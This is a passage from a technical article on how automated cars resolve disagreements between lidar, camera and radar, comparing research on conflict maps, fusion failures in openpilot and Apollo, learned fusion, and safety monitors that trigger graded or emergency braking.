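The last row shows a weakness. If the camera supplies five times as much evidence as the lidar, perhaps only because it takes more pictures, the cell becomes free. The result hides the conflict again, and this time the car may drive through a cell where the lidar has detected something. To follow the safety-first rule, an engineer would have to apply it to each sensor's evidence before adding the evidence up, or limit how much one sensor can contribute.

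### Two lidars, one of them crooked

Schumann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They mounted two lidars a metre apart on the simulated car's roof and turned one of them 5 degrees about its vertical axis. An error like this could come from a careless inspection or from months of vibration. It shifts an object 15 m away by 1.3 m, so the parked cars and street lights appeared in two places, and nothing in the data showed which lidar was right.

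The product formula marked a cell as occupied if either lidar detected something there, which enlarged the obstacles. The four-class method kept cells as occupied where both lidars detected an object, and marked the lamp posts and the edges of the parked cars as conflict.

The engineers then reduced the map to one figure for the health of the sensors, the degradation score. Before calculating it, the software enlarges the obstacles to allow for the size of the car. Where enlarged areas overlap, an occupied cell takes precedence over a conflicting one, a conflicting cell over an unknown one, and an unknown cell over a free one. The score counts the conflicting and occupied cells within 15 m and gives nearer cells more weight. A cell at distance d has the weight (15 − d)/15, so one at 3 m counts 0.8 and one at 12 m counts 0.2. The score is the conflicting cells' share of the total weight:

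score = conflicting weight / (conflicting weight + occupied weight).

A value of 0 means there are no conflicts, and a value of 1 means that every cell an ordinary grid would class as occupied is in conflict. Schumann and colleagues propose a limit of 0.1. Above that limit, the car should treat the situation as outside its operational design domain and alert the driver or whoever monitors it. It should then either make an emergency stop or, if its mission and the safety rules allow, continue using the conflict map.

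Schumann and colleagues tried increasing rotations and shifts in five places, three urban and two on a highway, and the score rose with the error in all of them. But the 5-degree rotation scored only about 0.09 in the parking-lot scene, just under the limit. In another scene the lidars were perfectly aligned, but their resolution had been cut to a quarter. Some beams hit the thin poles of a fence and others passed between them, and the score was about 0.07. These two scores are too close for a limit to separate a misaligned sensor from a fence that is hard to measure. Schumann and colleagues suggest also using results like the second to check, before a car goes on sale, whether its sensors can measure the places it will drive in.

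The score also depends on how much else is nearby. In a full car park, one disputed cell where a child is standing hardly changes the score. On an empty road, one disputed cell with no occupied cells around it gives a score of 1, and if there are no obstacles the score is undefined. The score is better for judging the sensors than for judging the danger from a particular object, where the map is more useful.

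### Driving towards a disputed area

Schumann and colleagues pass the map on to the path planner, the software that chooses a route around obstacles, because some conflicts shrink as the car approaches. A 5-degree rotation displaces an object by 1.3 m at a distance of 15 m but by only 44 cm at 5 m. A lidar mounted 30 cm too far to the left produces the same 30 cm error at any distance. The car can't tell from far away which kind of error it has, so the planner lets it drive closer to find out which.

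The path planner may draw a path through conflicting cells, but it adds a penalty for each metre inside them, so it chooses a route without conflicts if the detour is short. It marks the conflicting stretches for the trajectory planner, which sets the car's speed, and the car must not drive over them until the conflict is resolved. Once a conflicting cell is less than 5 m away, the software reclassifies it as occupied, so the strict safety-first rule applies again.

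In one simulated scene, the misaligned car had to go through a narrow passage. The ordinary grid showed the passage as blocked, so the planner searched for a way round. With the conflict class, the planner drew a path through the passage, most of it marked as disputed. By the time the car reached the entrance, half of the passage was free of conflict, and the car reached its goal without a collision. In a second scene, the car had to park beside other cars, and the conflict remained. At 5 m the disputed cells became occupied and the planner moved the goal, as an ordinary planner had done from the start.

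These results come from single scenes in a simulator and include no collision rates. The approach also relies on the car being able to stop short of the disputed cells, and Schumann and colleagues leave passing the conflict to the trajectory planner for future work. With the delay and braking in BMW's model, a car can stop within 5 m only at speeds up to about 20 km/h. At 30 m/s on a motorway, the strict rule would have to apply again while the car is still at least 79 m away. At that distance, a 5-degree error puts an object almost 7 m out of place, about two lanes, so the conflict is unlikely to have been resolved by then. The method suits car parks, yards and slow streets much better than motorways.

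Both sensors in the test were lidars. The mathematics works for any kind of sensor, but a camera and a lidar disagree for many reasons besides a crooked bracket. Schumann and colleagues list differences between kinds of sensor among the conflicts that getting closer may not resolve.

### When fixed priorities pick the wrong sensor

Engineers can also settle conflicts with a fixed order of priority. openpilot, an open-source Level 2 driver assistance system from comma.ai, did so in the version that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*. It combined camera and radar data to find the vehicle ahead. At very low speed, close to another vehicle, it used the nearest radar detection. In all other cases it checked the camera first. If the camera software's confidence in a vehicle ahead was 50 per cent or lower, the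 system registered no vehicle, whatever the radar had measured. Otherwise, it looked for a radar detection that matched the camera's and used the radar's measurements.

Openpilot counted a radar detection only if the camera confirmed it, which is close to the opposite of the safety-first rule. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 m away. The radar measured 3.9 m and the camera estimated 11.8 m. The camera's confidence was far below the limit, so openpilot registered no vehicle, did not slow down and hit the cyclist. In another simulated crash, a car ahead collided with a second car and blocked the road. The radar was accurate, but the camera software's confidence was 49.9 per cent, and openpilot drove into the blocked lane.

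A third crash happened even though the system used the radar. The camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, so the step that matches camera and radar readings picked the radar detection closest to that wrong distance, which came from a truck in the next lane. openpilot braked based on the truck's position, too late to avoid the car ahead.

Zhong and colleagues found these crashes with a search program that ran openpilot in CARLA on a local road and a highway bend, with six other vehicles. The program varied the other vehicles' behaviour, the weather and the light, and kept the scenarios in which the merged result was wrong although one sensor was right. The researchers then replayed each crash, changing only the fusion method to an ideal rule that chose whichever sensor was closer to the truth. They attributed a crash to the fusion if it disappeared in the replay. They found more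 than 150 such cases, some with openpilot's own logic and some with a second method from the software company MathWorks. These cases show that the flaw existed, but their number doesn't measure how often it would cause a crash on the road, because the search deliberately looked for failures and the simulation had no driver to brake.

Trusting the radar more does not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that a car that always relied on the closest radar detection might follow a slow vehicle in the neighbouring lane and never pass it. Their repair started from the MathWorks method, which treats the radar as a separate source, and added a memory of vehicles drifting towards the car's lane. It avoided 137 of the 182 distinct crashes. They tested it only on crashes they had already found, so it may cause new ones.

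That study is several years old and concerns one version of one system. More recent tests cover cars meant to drive without human help. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected faults into Apollo, the Level 4 software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then merges the results. The researchers modelled sixteen kinds of camera fault, such as raindrops on the lens or a bump that shifts the camera, and a set of lidar faults, such as a misaligned housing or a detector flooded by headlights. They ran each scenario with and without the fault so they could discard violations that would have happened anyway.

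The faults caused Apollo to commit safety violations, and more than 60 per cent of these recurred when the engineers repeated the tests with a real car. The result shows that a second kind of sensor and a fusion step are not enough to make a car tolerate a fault in the first kind. It doesn't show that Apollo gave more weight to the wrong sensor, because Tian and colleagues tested whether the car stayed safe with a faulty sensor, not whether another sensor was correct.

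### Letting training settle the disagreement

In many current designs, the software learns how much to rely on each sensor during training instead of following a written order of priority. Each sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into long lists of numbers called features. The software places the features from all the sensors on a common map of the car's surroundings, and further layers combine them to detect objects. During training, a program compares these objects with the correct labels and adjusts millions of weights to reduce the errors. If the lidar is right more often than the camera in a certain kind of scene, the adjustments make the network rely more on the lidar in similar scenes.

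A trained network can combine sensor data far better than a fixed priority can, because it can learn combinations that no engineer would think to write down, but what it learns depends on its training examples. According to *SARFusion* (2026), most high-scoring camera-lidar networks merge the data along fixed paths and rarely adapt to how reliable each sensor is in a given scene. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) cites a benchmark with ten kinds of degraded sensor data, in which a network's robustness depended strongly on how it fused the data.

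*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) shows that a network combining camera and lidar can depend mostly on lidar to detect objects. It scores networks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. Its own network scored 0.67 with both sensors and 0.64 without the camera data. Without the lidar data, the best score for any network in the comparison was 0.35. These results fit Mobileye's warning that joint training lets a network rely on whichever sensor gives the easiest answer.

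Some researchers try to make the network respond to disagreement between sensors. Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar's *FDSNet* scores how far the features from different sensors diverge and uses the score to choose whether to merge the data early, midway or late. Since the score can be logged and read, it could also serve as a warning to the rest of the car.

### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo, which argues that a driverless car needs all three kinds of sensor, has described its fusion in general terms. On *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* (2025), Hannah Fry asked the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke which sensor has the final say when they disagree. He answered that it is "not like they're voting" and compared the sensors to a pair of eyes. The left eye places the nose on the right, the right eye places it on the left, and the brain merges the two views without choosing between them. He said the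 car is "very literally" updating a belief, and that more information from different sources, even noisy information, can only improve the estimate.

The comparison fits some conflicts better than others. Two eyes disagree about the nose because of their positions, and both are right. When a lidar reports an object and a camera shows an empty lane, one of them may be wrong, and merging the two does not make both correct. The claim about extra information holds if the system knows how reliable each source is. In the earlier example with the poor radar, adding its scores to the camera's made errors more frequent. A plain belief update can also depart from the safety-first rule, as when the odds formula turned the lidar's 0.9 into 0.5.

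Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their meaning and a set of learned features. A slower model uses mainly camera data to handle unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and where the car should go. Engineers can train all three components together, so training on a driving error can also change how the encoder merges sensor data.

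In February 2026, Waymo described the cameras, radar and lidar of its sixth-generation car as a "unified system" whose learned models draw as much information as possible from each sensor. Lidar and radar provide redundancy where a camera's view is limited. Neither statement explains what happens to an object that only one sensor detects. A diagram in the conference slides *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows objects and sensor features passing from the encoder to the decoder, with no separate output for each sensor. The diagram is simplified and may omit such an output, so it is weak evidence that none exists.

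In its August 2026 article on ten lessons from driverless driving, Waymo warned that a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands risks failures that are hard to explain. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety requirements. To address this, Waymo uses a separate safety layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

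Whether that layer would catch a fusion error depends on what information it uses. According to the December 2025 post, the objects the model produces make validation in the car possible, and the decoder also generates signals for that validation. If the layer has no other information about the road, it will also miss any pedestrian the encoder lost when merging the sensor data, and the path will look safe. BMW's voter avoids this by working from the individual channels. Waymo calls its layer independent, and it may have its own access to sensor data, but the posts do not say so, and a safety reviewer should ask.

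### Finding out afterwards which sensor mattered

Engineers can inspect every weight in a trained network, but no single weight shows how much the network relied on the lidar in a particular scene. After the first merging layer, each value the network computes mixes data from several sensors, and later layers apply thresholds whose effect depends on the mixture.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate the sensors' contributions after the network has fused them. The method runs the network once on the full data and records what each nonlinear step did, such as which units it switched off. It then runs the network again with those steps frozen. The frozen network is linear, so its output is exactly the sum of a camera part, a radar part and a remainder that belongs to neither.

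A test of the separation replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The radar part of the output changed almost completely (its correlation with its earlier value was 0.05), and the camera part did not change. In the ordinary network, the same swap also changed the camera's apparent contribution, which had a correlation of 0.76 with its earlier value. In one example, the method shows that the network detected a vehicle because of the radar, while the camera part was inconclusive. After a needless stop or a crash, engineers could use the method to find out which sensor the network had relied on.

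The method has limits as evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. The frozen steps come from the run with all the sensors, so the camera part differs from what the network would output using the camera alone. The remainder contains interactions between sensors and can detect some vehicles on its own. Networks with attention layers, which are now common, multiply features from different sensors together, and Park and colleagues concede that nobody can assign those products to one sensor. The method also explains only one output at a time, so it cannot guarantee how the network will weigh the sensors in a new scene.

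### Measuring reliability outside the network

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, complain that the weights in fusion networks are "neither characterized nor auditable". They ran two separate detectors over the same scenes, one using only camera data and the other only lidar data, instead of looking inside a fusion network. They then recorded which detector found each real object. The table gives their results, in per cent, for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the lidar's detections that the camera missed.

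| Distance | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses among lidar detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 33 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 47 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 50 |
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 37 |

The detectors therefore often disagree. Of the objects that at least one detector found, 45 per cent were found by only one, so a car that required both to agree would ignore nearly half of them. Many of the objects found by only one detector were distant, partly hidden or nowhere near the car's path, so the share should be lower for obstacles in the lane ahead.

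The last column also corrects the example at the start of this section, where the camera's value of 0.1 cut the odds of an obstacle by a factor of nine. If the camera almost never reports an object in an empty cell, then not reporting one should cut the odds by a factor of about six within 10 m, three at 10 to 30 m and only two beyond 50 m. With a lidar value of 0.9 and an even prior, the merged probability is then 60 per cent within 10 m and 82 per cent beyond 50 m, instead of 50 per cent. If an engineer gives the camera the same weight at every distance, the car will dismiss correct lidar detections far down the road, where it most needs time to brake.

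Distance alone isn't enough to decide which sensor to trust. The share of objects that only the camera detected was 16.8 per cent for traffic cones, 13.7 per cent for pedestrians and 2.9 per cent for trucks. Cones had a higher share than trucks because small objects return few lidar points. The camera-only share peaked at 10 to 30 m, where many designs assume that lidar is the better sensor. Lidar had a larger advantage behind the car than in front, probably because the rear camera had a wider lens.

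Cao and colleagues turned these patterns into a map that gives each cell two reliability scores, one for the camera and one for the lidar. The scores depend only on distance, direction and the density of lidar points, so anyone can check whether a cell's scores make sense before the car is on the road. They fed the map into four existing fusion networks. Mean average precision (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose by 1.3 and 1.1 points in two networks that adapt little to the scene, and by 0.4 in a third. The most adaptive network had presumably already learned much the same pattern, and its gain of 0.1 could be chance.

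A reviewer can only partly inspect the combined system, because the network multiplies the map's scores by a learned factor. On one network, BEVFusion, using weights from the map alone improved accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.1. Giving up 0.4 points for weights that a reviewer can read seems reasonable, at least for the objects that determine whether the car brakes.

The map has a large gap because Cao and colleagues counted only how often each sensor detects a real object, not how often it reports one that isn't there. Even if a lidar detects 69 per cent of objects, an engineer can't judge how far to trust a single lidar detection without also knowing how many false ones it reports. The data also have no per-object measure of light or weather, so the engineer can't use the map to decide how much to trust a camera facing the setting sun.

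The experiment suggests a simple way to keep conflicts visible in a car with learned fusion. The car can run a small detector for each sensor alongside the merged network and record every case in which a detector finds an obstacle in the lane that the merged result omits. BMW's and Mobileye's designs already have such separate channels. They need more computing power, but they let the planner respond to a conflict while it lasts and let engineers review every obstacle that the fusion removed.

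## Choosing what the car does while the conflict lasts

A car can treat a reported obstacle as real without making an emergency stop. It can wait for another reading, ease off and lengthen the gap ahead, brake gently, brake hard, steer around the spot, or make a minimal risk manoeuvre. The safety-first rule requires that the car can still avoid the obstacle if it is there. How long the car can put off hard braking depends on its speed and its distance from the obstacle, so an engineer can calculate it in advance.

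### What waiting costs

A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 75 m away and the car starts braking half a second late. It covers 15 m in that time, has only 60 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). When a car at speed v has exactly enough room to stop at deceleration a, a delay of t seconds leads to an impact at

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × t).

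| Delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 0.25 s | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 13 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 1 s | 19 m/s (68 km/h) |

The first tenth of a second of delay in braking adds more to the impact speed than any later tenth. Every source of delay therefore matters, including the sensors, the filters that ignore brief detections, the vote and the brakes. Uber built a one-second delay into its test cars so that they would not brake for false alarms.

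Waiting is much safer when the object is further away. A car travelling at speed v towards an object at distance D can wait (D − v²/2a)/v before it has to brake at deceleration a. If lidar reports an object at 120 m, this is (120 − 75)/30, or 1.5 seconds. A lidar that scans ten times a second would complete 15 more sweeps in that time, enough for many false detections to disappear. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues call this deadline the last safe intervention time. The car calculates it as if the object were real, even if it does not yet brake.

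The same calculation applies to an object that disappears from the data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker, the software that follows objects from one frame to the next, keeps track of the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, all 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds. A shorter limit would make the tracker drop real obstacles sooner, and a longer one would make the car brake longer for false detections that have already disappeared.

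### Why early, gentle braking is cheap

A car that waits as long as it can before braking has to brake hard if the object is real. Slowing gently while it waits reduces the braking it will need later. The table shows a car at 30 m/s that receives a lidar report of an object 120 m ahead and takes two seconds to find out whether the report is true. If the report is false, the car accelerates back to 30 m/s at 1 m/s².

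| Response during the two seconds | Braking then needed if the object is real | Gap lost to the car behind | Time lost if it is not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| Ease off (1 m/s²) | 6.3 m/s² | up to 3 m | 0.1 s |
| Brake gently (2 m/s²) | 5.3 m/s² | up to 6 m | 0.4 s |
| Brake moderately (3 m/s²) | 4.4 m/s² | up to 9 m | 0.8 s |
| Brake hard (6 m/s²) | 2.3 m/s² | up to 18 m | 2.8 s |

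The figures in the third column apply if the driver behind copies the braking 1.5 seconds later. The gap then shrinks by at most the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. A full stop from 30 m/s shrinks it by up to 45 m, as calculated earlier, while two seconds of gentle braking shrink it by up to 6 m. Few drivers follow closer than 6 m at motorway speed, so a false alarm does little harm if the car detects it before losing much speed.

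This also changes how much evidence the car needs. With the harms of 100 and 1 used earlier, the threshold for an emergency stop was about 1 per cent. Suppose that two seconds of gentle braking do 0.01 units of harm if the obstacle isn't there and avert only a tenth of the harm if it is. The car should then brake gently whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 0.1 per cent. In the earlier motorway example, 0.2 per cent of the reports from a channel with ten false alarms an hour were correct. Ignoring them all did less harm than stopping for every one, but braking gently for each does less harm than either.

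Given these two thresholds, a sensible sequence is for the car to slow gently at the first credible report, brake harder as evidence accumulates, and make an emergency stop at the deadline unless a sensor has given it good reason to dismiss the object. The car still needs the deadline because gentle braking alone may not stop it in time. At 2 m/s², a car needs 225 m to stop from 30 m/s, which is farther than many sensors can detect a person lying on the road.

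### Slowing down in fog

Fog produces both kinds of error in lidar and shortens its range. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb, based on how strongly air absorbs laser light, that the range falls to about a tenth in haze and about a hundredth in dense fog.

A lidar with a range of 100 m in clear weather would have a range of 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 100 m from about 32 m/s, within 10 m from 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) and within 1 m from walking pace. If lidar were the only sensor working, the car would have to slow almost to a halt in dense fog. Radar can detect obstacles much farther away in fog, but a car that uses this extra range is relying on radar alone.

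Driving more slowly also makes a needless stop less dangerous. This is unusual, because most measures that reduce one error increase the other. The main drawback is a longer journey, but a car doing 30 km/h among faster vehicles is also a hazard, so it has to slow down gradually or leave the road. The car must also recognise the fog, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

### Checking the plan

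The car needs software that can carry out these responses when the main driving software misses an obstacle. BMW's and Mobileye's designs let a majority of sensors override the main software. Many other designs use a single, simpler channel that watches the main software and can intervene. Engineers call the pair a commander and monitor, or a doer and checker.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early on-road system built at Toyota's Woven Planet. A neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving planned the car's path. A fallback layer then checked whether the path was physically possible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided other road users. If the path failed a check, the layer replaced it with the most similar acceptable path from a set of simple options, which ranged from keeping speed, through keeping distance, to making an emergency stop.

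| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The safety check reduced both collisions, by 95 per cent, and uncomfortable braking. Overly passive driving, in which the simulated car fell well behind the human driver's recorded position, rose by 29.5 per cent. The simulated car still had about one collision every 217 miles, although the simulation counted coming within 5 cm of an object as a collision. In more than 150 miles of supervised driving in San Francisco, the fallback layer was in control 7.9 per cent of the time.

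SafetyNet's check relied on the objects that the car's perception software reported, so the 95 per cent reduction provides no evidence about missed detections. To catch those, the checking layer needs its own way of finding obstacles.

### Perception Simplex: a check with provable limits

Perception Simplex adds a separate safety layer to Baidu's Apollo software. Apollo still controls the journey, while the safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data with a geometric method that uses no machine learning. Bansal and colleagues chose this method because they could work out exactly what it can and can't detect, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

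The lidar records points on the road and on objects in vertical columns. In each column, the software starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks the point as part of an obstacle.

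The engineers use the beam angles and the lidar's height to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the method to always detect it at a given distance. This minimum height is roughly kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor. For the lidar in Waymo's public data, it was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 m. A car or a standing adult is well above that limit, but a strip of tyre is not.

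The safety layer doesn't need to identify what it has found. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, an earlier paper by the same group (Bansal, Kim and colleagues), explains that to avoid a collision, a planner needs to know which parts of the road are blocked, but not whether a cyclist or a bin is blocking them. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only makes the car stop early, but overestimating it may cause a collision. The engineers therefore allow an overestimate of at most 10 cm plus 5 per cent of the distance.

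The safety layer brakes hard only if Apollo has failed to detect an obstacle that could collide with the car within the time the car needs to stop. This narrows the any-one rule, since one lidar channel can trigger the brakes, but only for nearby obstacles. If Apollo detects the obstacle later, the layer releases its override, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer, which may be better to hit than to avoid by swerving into other traffic. The layer can't compare those outcomes, so it leaves the decision to Apollo.

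The guaranteed detection distance also sets a safe speed. If the layer takes L seconds to react and can detect a relevant obstacle at distance D, the car can stop in time if its speed is at most

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulated setup, the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle is 0.75 m tall. This gives a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), corresponding to a detection distance of about 21 m. The delay is optimistic because it leaves out the time the brakes take to act. With the half-second delay from BMW's model, the limit would be about 14 m/s (52 km/h). The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not an oncoming car.

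The engineers tested the method on 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, in 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. An automatic comparison with the data's labels found 163 apparent misses. The engineers inspected these and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or out of place, and the other ten to one vehicle that the software had split in two, so no misses remained. This is good evidence that the geometry works, but weak evidence of how often the method fails. The count includes the same vehicle in successive frames, and even 7,565 independent successes would be far too few to show that the method meets BMW's limit of one failure in two million.

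They also ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In some runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output. The car with the safety layer did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment when it was below the speed limit, but it had more collisions above the limit.

False alarms are the main gap in the evidence. Bansal and colleagues did not count them in the Waymo data, and their proof doesn't cover the later steps that filter them out. They found that the safety layer made little difference to the car's speed, but in that test the car started at 1 m/s. If the car made an emergency stop from the speed limit, a driver behind would need to have left a gap of about 27 m. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a successor to this design, identifies allowing only a full stop as a cause of overly conservative driving.

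### Reducing the monitor's false alarms

In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) at Intel Labs tackled false alarms. Their monitor also checks lidar data with a rule about height and slope, but it uses neural networks for doubtful cases. The rule scores each lidar point from 0 to 1, with scores close to 1 for points well above the road and low enough to hit the car. The monitor always keeps points that score above 0.9 and drops those that score 0.5 or less. For those in between, it consults two networks, one working from lidar and the other from camera images, and keeps the point if they provide enough support.

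The networks can therefore add obstacles but can't remove one that the rule clearly detects. The safety-first rule applies strictly to clear evidence, and ambiguous evidence needs confirmation. Because the rule needs no training data, it can also detect kinds of object that the networks weren't trained on.

The researchers tested the monitor on 3,046 objects from recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

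| Method | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone, keeping every point above 0.5 | 4 | 539 |
| Rule alone, keeping only points above 0.9 | 15 | 41 |
| Complete monitor | 4 | 59 |
| Ordinary detection network, confidence threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| Ordinary detection network, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| The same network at 0.5, corrected by the monitor | 4 | 62 |

The complete monitor missed as few objects as the most cautious version of the rule but raised about a ninth as many false alarms. All four objects it missed were largely hidden behind another vehicle that it had detected. The ordinary network missed a clearly visible cyclist at a threshold of 0.3, and at 0.4 it also missed a truck directly ahead.

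Buerkle and colleagues report a miss rate below 0.2 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of the monitor's reports that were false, 59 out of 3,101, so an engineer can't compare it with the earlier limit of one needless emergency stop in 20,000 hours. The share would also be higher on an empty road, where the car meets fewer real objects than in Lyft's recordings. One of the networks was trained on frames from the same scenes as the test frames, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new scenes.

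The monitor checks only the road up to 36 m ahead. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 18 m/s (65 km/h) or less, so the result doesn't apply to motorways.

The causes of the false alarms suggest that many would be harmless with a graded response. Some came from bushes at the edge of the road, others from low branches, and one from spray behind a vehicle. Buerkle and colleagues expect that the spray would only make the car leave a slightly longer gap to the vehicle ahead, but this depends on the car easing off rather than making an emergency stop for every report.

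### Planning around the doubtful object

A monitor can also raise a false alarm because it is less precise than the main software. If it overestimates a parked car's width by half a metre, a safe path past the car looks like a collision. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević propose giving the main planner the monitor's map of free road before it plans a path.

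The planner looks for a path only through areas that both maps show as free. The monitor then checks that path against its own map. The path should pass, because the planner already left room for the parked car's exaggerated width.

If the car keeps only the road that both channels mark as free, it treats an obstacle reported by either channel as real. This is the strict safety-first rule, but the car responds by choosing a different path instead of braking hard. If a faulty monitor reports obstacles that don't exist, the planner has less room, but the merged map never includes road that the main software marks as blocked.

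Mehmed and colleagues built an abstract model of the system and used software to prove properties of every possible sequence of its states. They assume that only one part fails at a time, and they leave other methods to handle cases where the monitor wrongly accepts a dangerous path. The proof doesn't show that the planner will always find a path. A ghost in the middle of a single-lane road leaves no way around, so the car still has to stop, though it can stop gently if warned early enough.

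*HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for driverless racing cars, treats missed detections as highly critical, but also warns that a car may drive erratically when it tries to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. With traffic in the next lane, swerving can be worse than braking moderately.

### The Safety Shell: switching to another driver

The Safety Shell gives the car two or three complete driving systems, each with its own perception and planner. An arbiter checks each system's planned path against every system's map of obstacles and estimates the risk from the chance and severity of a collision. If any map shows a dangerous collision on the current path, the arbiter works out the latest time for a safe intervention.

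It then follows three rules. If the preferred system's path is safe, the car uses it. If the current path is becoming dangerous and another system has a safe one, the car switches to that system. If no system has a safe path, the car makes an emergency stop, but only just before the deadline.

How early the car switches depends on a setting for each system, the consideration time. Hanselaar and colleagues calculate a starting value from the braking they would like to use:

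consideration time = (v/2) × (1/comfortable braking − 1/emergency braking).

At 20 m/s, with emergency braking at 8 m/s², the arbiter has to switch about 1.6 seconds before the deadline if the new system is to brake at 3.5 m/s². If the engineers accept 4.5 m/s², it can wait until 1 second before. One suggestion is to give a system that often reports ghosts a short consideration time, so that its false alarms have time to disappear. The car then has to brake harder when the obstacle is real.

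In one simulated example, a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The preferred system places the pedestrian too far from the road, while the second system places them correctly. The deadline is 1.6 seconds away and the second system's consideration time is 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waits for the preferred system to correct its error. A tenth of a second later the error remains, so the arbiter switches to the second system. The car continues without emergency braking.

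The researchers compared the Safety Shell with simpler designs in simulations at 8 to 25 m/s. In the ghost test, only the second channel reported a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane. In another test, the first two channels both missed a real object.

| Design | Peak braking for a ghost pedestrian | Runs that continued past the ghost | Collisions when two channels miss the same object |
|---|---|---|---|
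| One monitor that triggers an emergency stop | 8 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Planner uses only road that both channels consider free | 0.6 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| Two monitors that enforce minimum distances | 8 m/s² | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two systems | 0.2 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three systems | 0.2 m/s² | 100% | 0% |

When only the first channel missed an object, every design in the table avoided a collision, while a car with a single channel always crashed. The designs differ most in their response to ghosts. A fixed emergency response produced maximum braking, while a planner that could find a way round the ghost hardly braked. Because the channels were equally good in all the designs, the amount of needless braking depended more on the response than on detection.

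In the last column, both channels missed the same object, and every two-channel design did as badly as a car with only one channel. The designs with a third channel avoided the collision because the researchers had left that channel working.

These percentages show how each design handles a particular error, but not how often such errors would occur on the road. Apart from the errors the researchers introduced, every channel detected everything correctly and accurately predicted other road users' movements for the next three seconds. The limit for unacceptable risk reflected the experimenter's own sense of danger. Hanselaar and colleagues also say they know of no method for measuring how different two systems are. Building two or three complete driving systems would cost far more than adding a simple monitor.

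### Rewriting the condition for braking

The engineer can also change the condition that triggers the response. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) use the fact that real obstacles have a minimum size. If every relevant object covers at least six cells of an occupancy grid, then "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are equivalent when the grid is correct, but they respond very differently to errors.

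In one example, the software checks 15 cells in front of the car. It marks an occupied cell correctly 85 per cent of the time, and wrongly marks an empty cell as occupied 20 per cent of the time. A real obstacle covers exactly six cells.

| Occupied cells required | Triggers on an empty road | Triggers for a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | more than 99.99% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
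| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells instead of one cuts false triggers by a factor of about 16, but the car then fails to respond to one real obstacle in six. No car could use that condition alone for emergency braking. A more sensible rule would have the car ease off when four cells are occupied and brake hard when six are.

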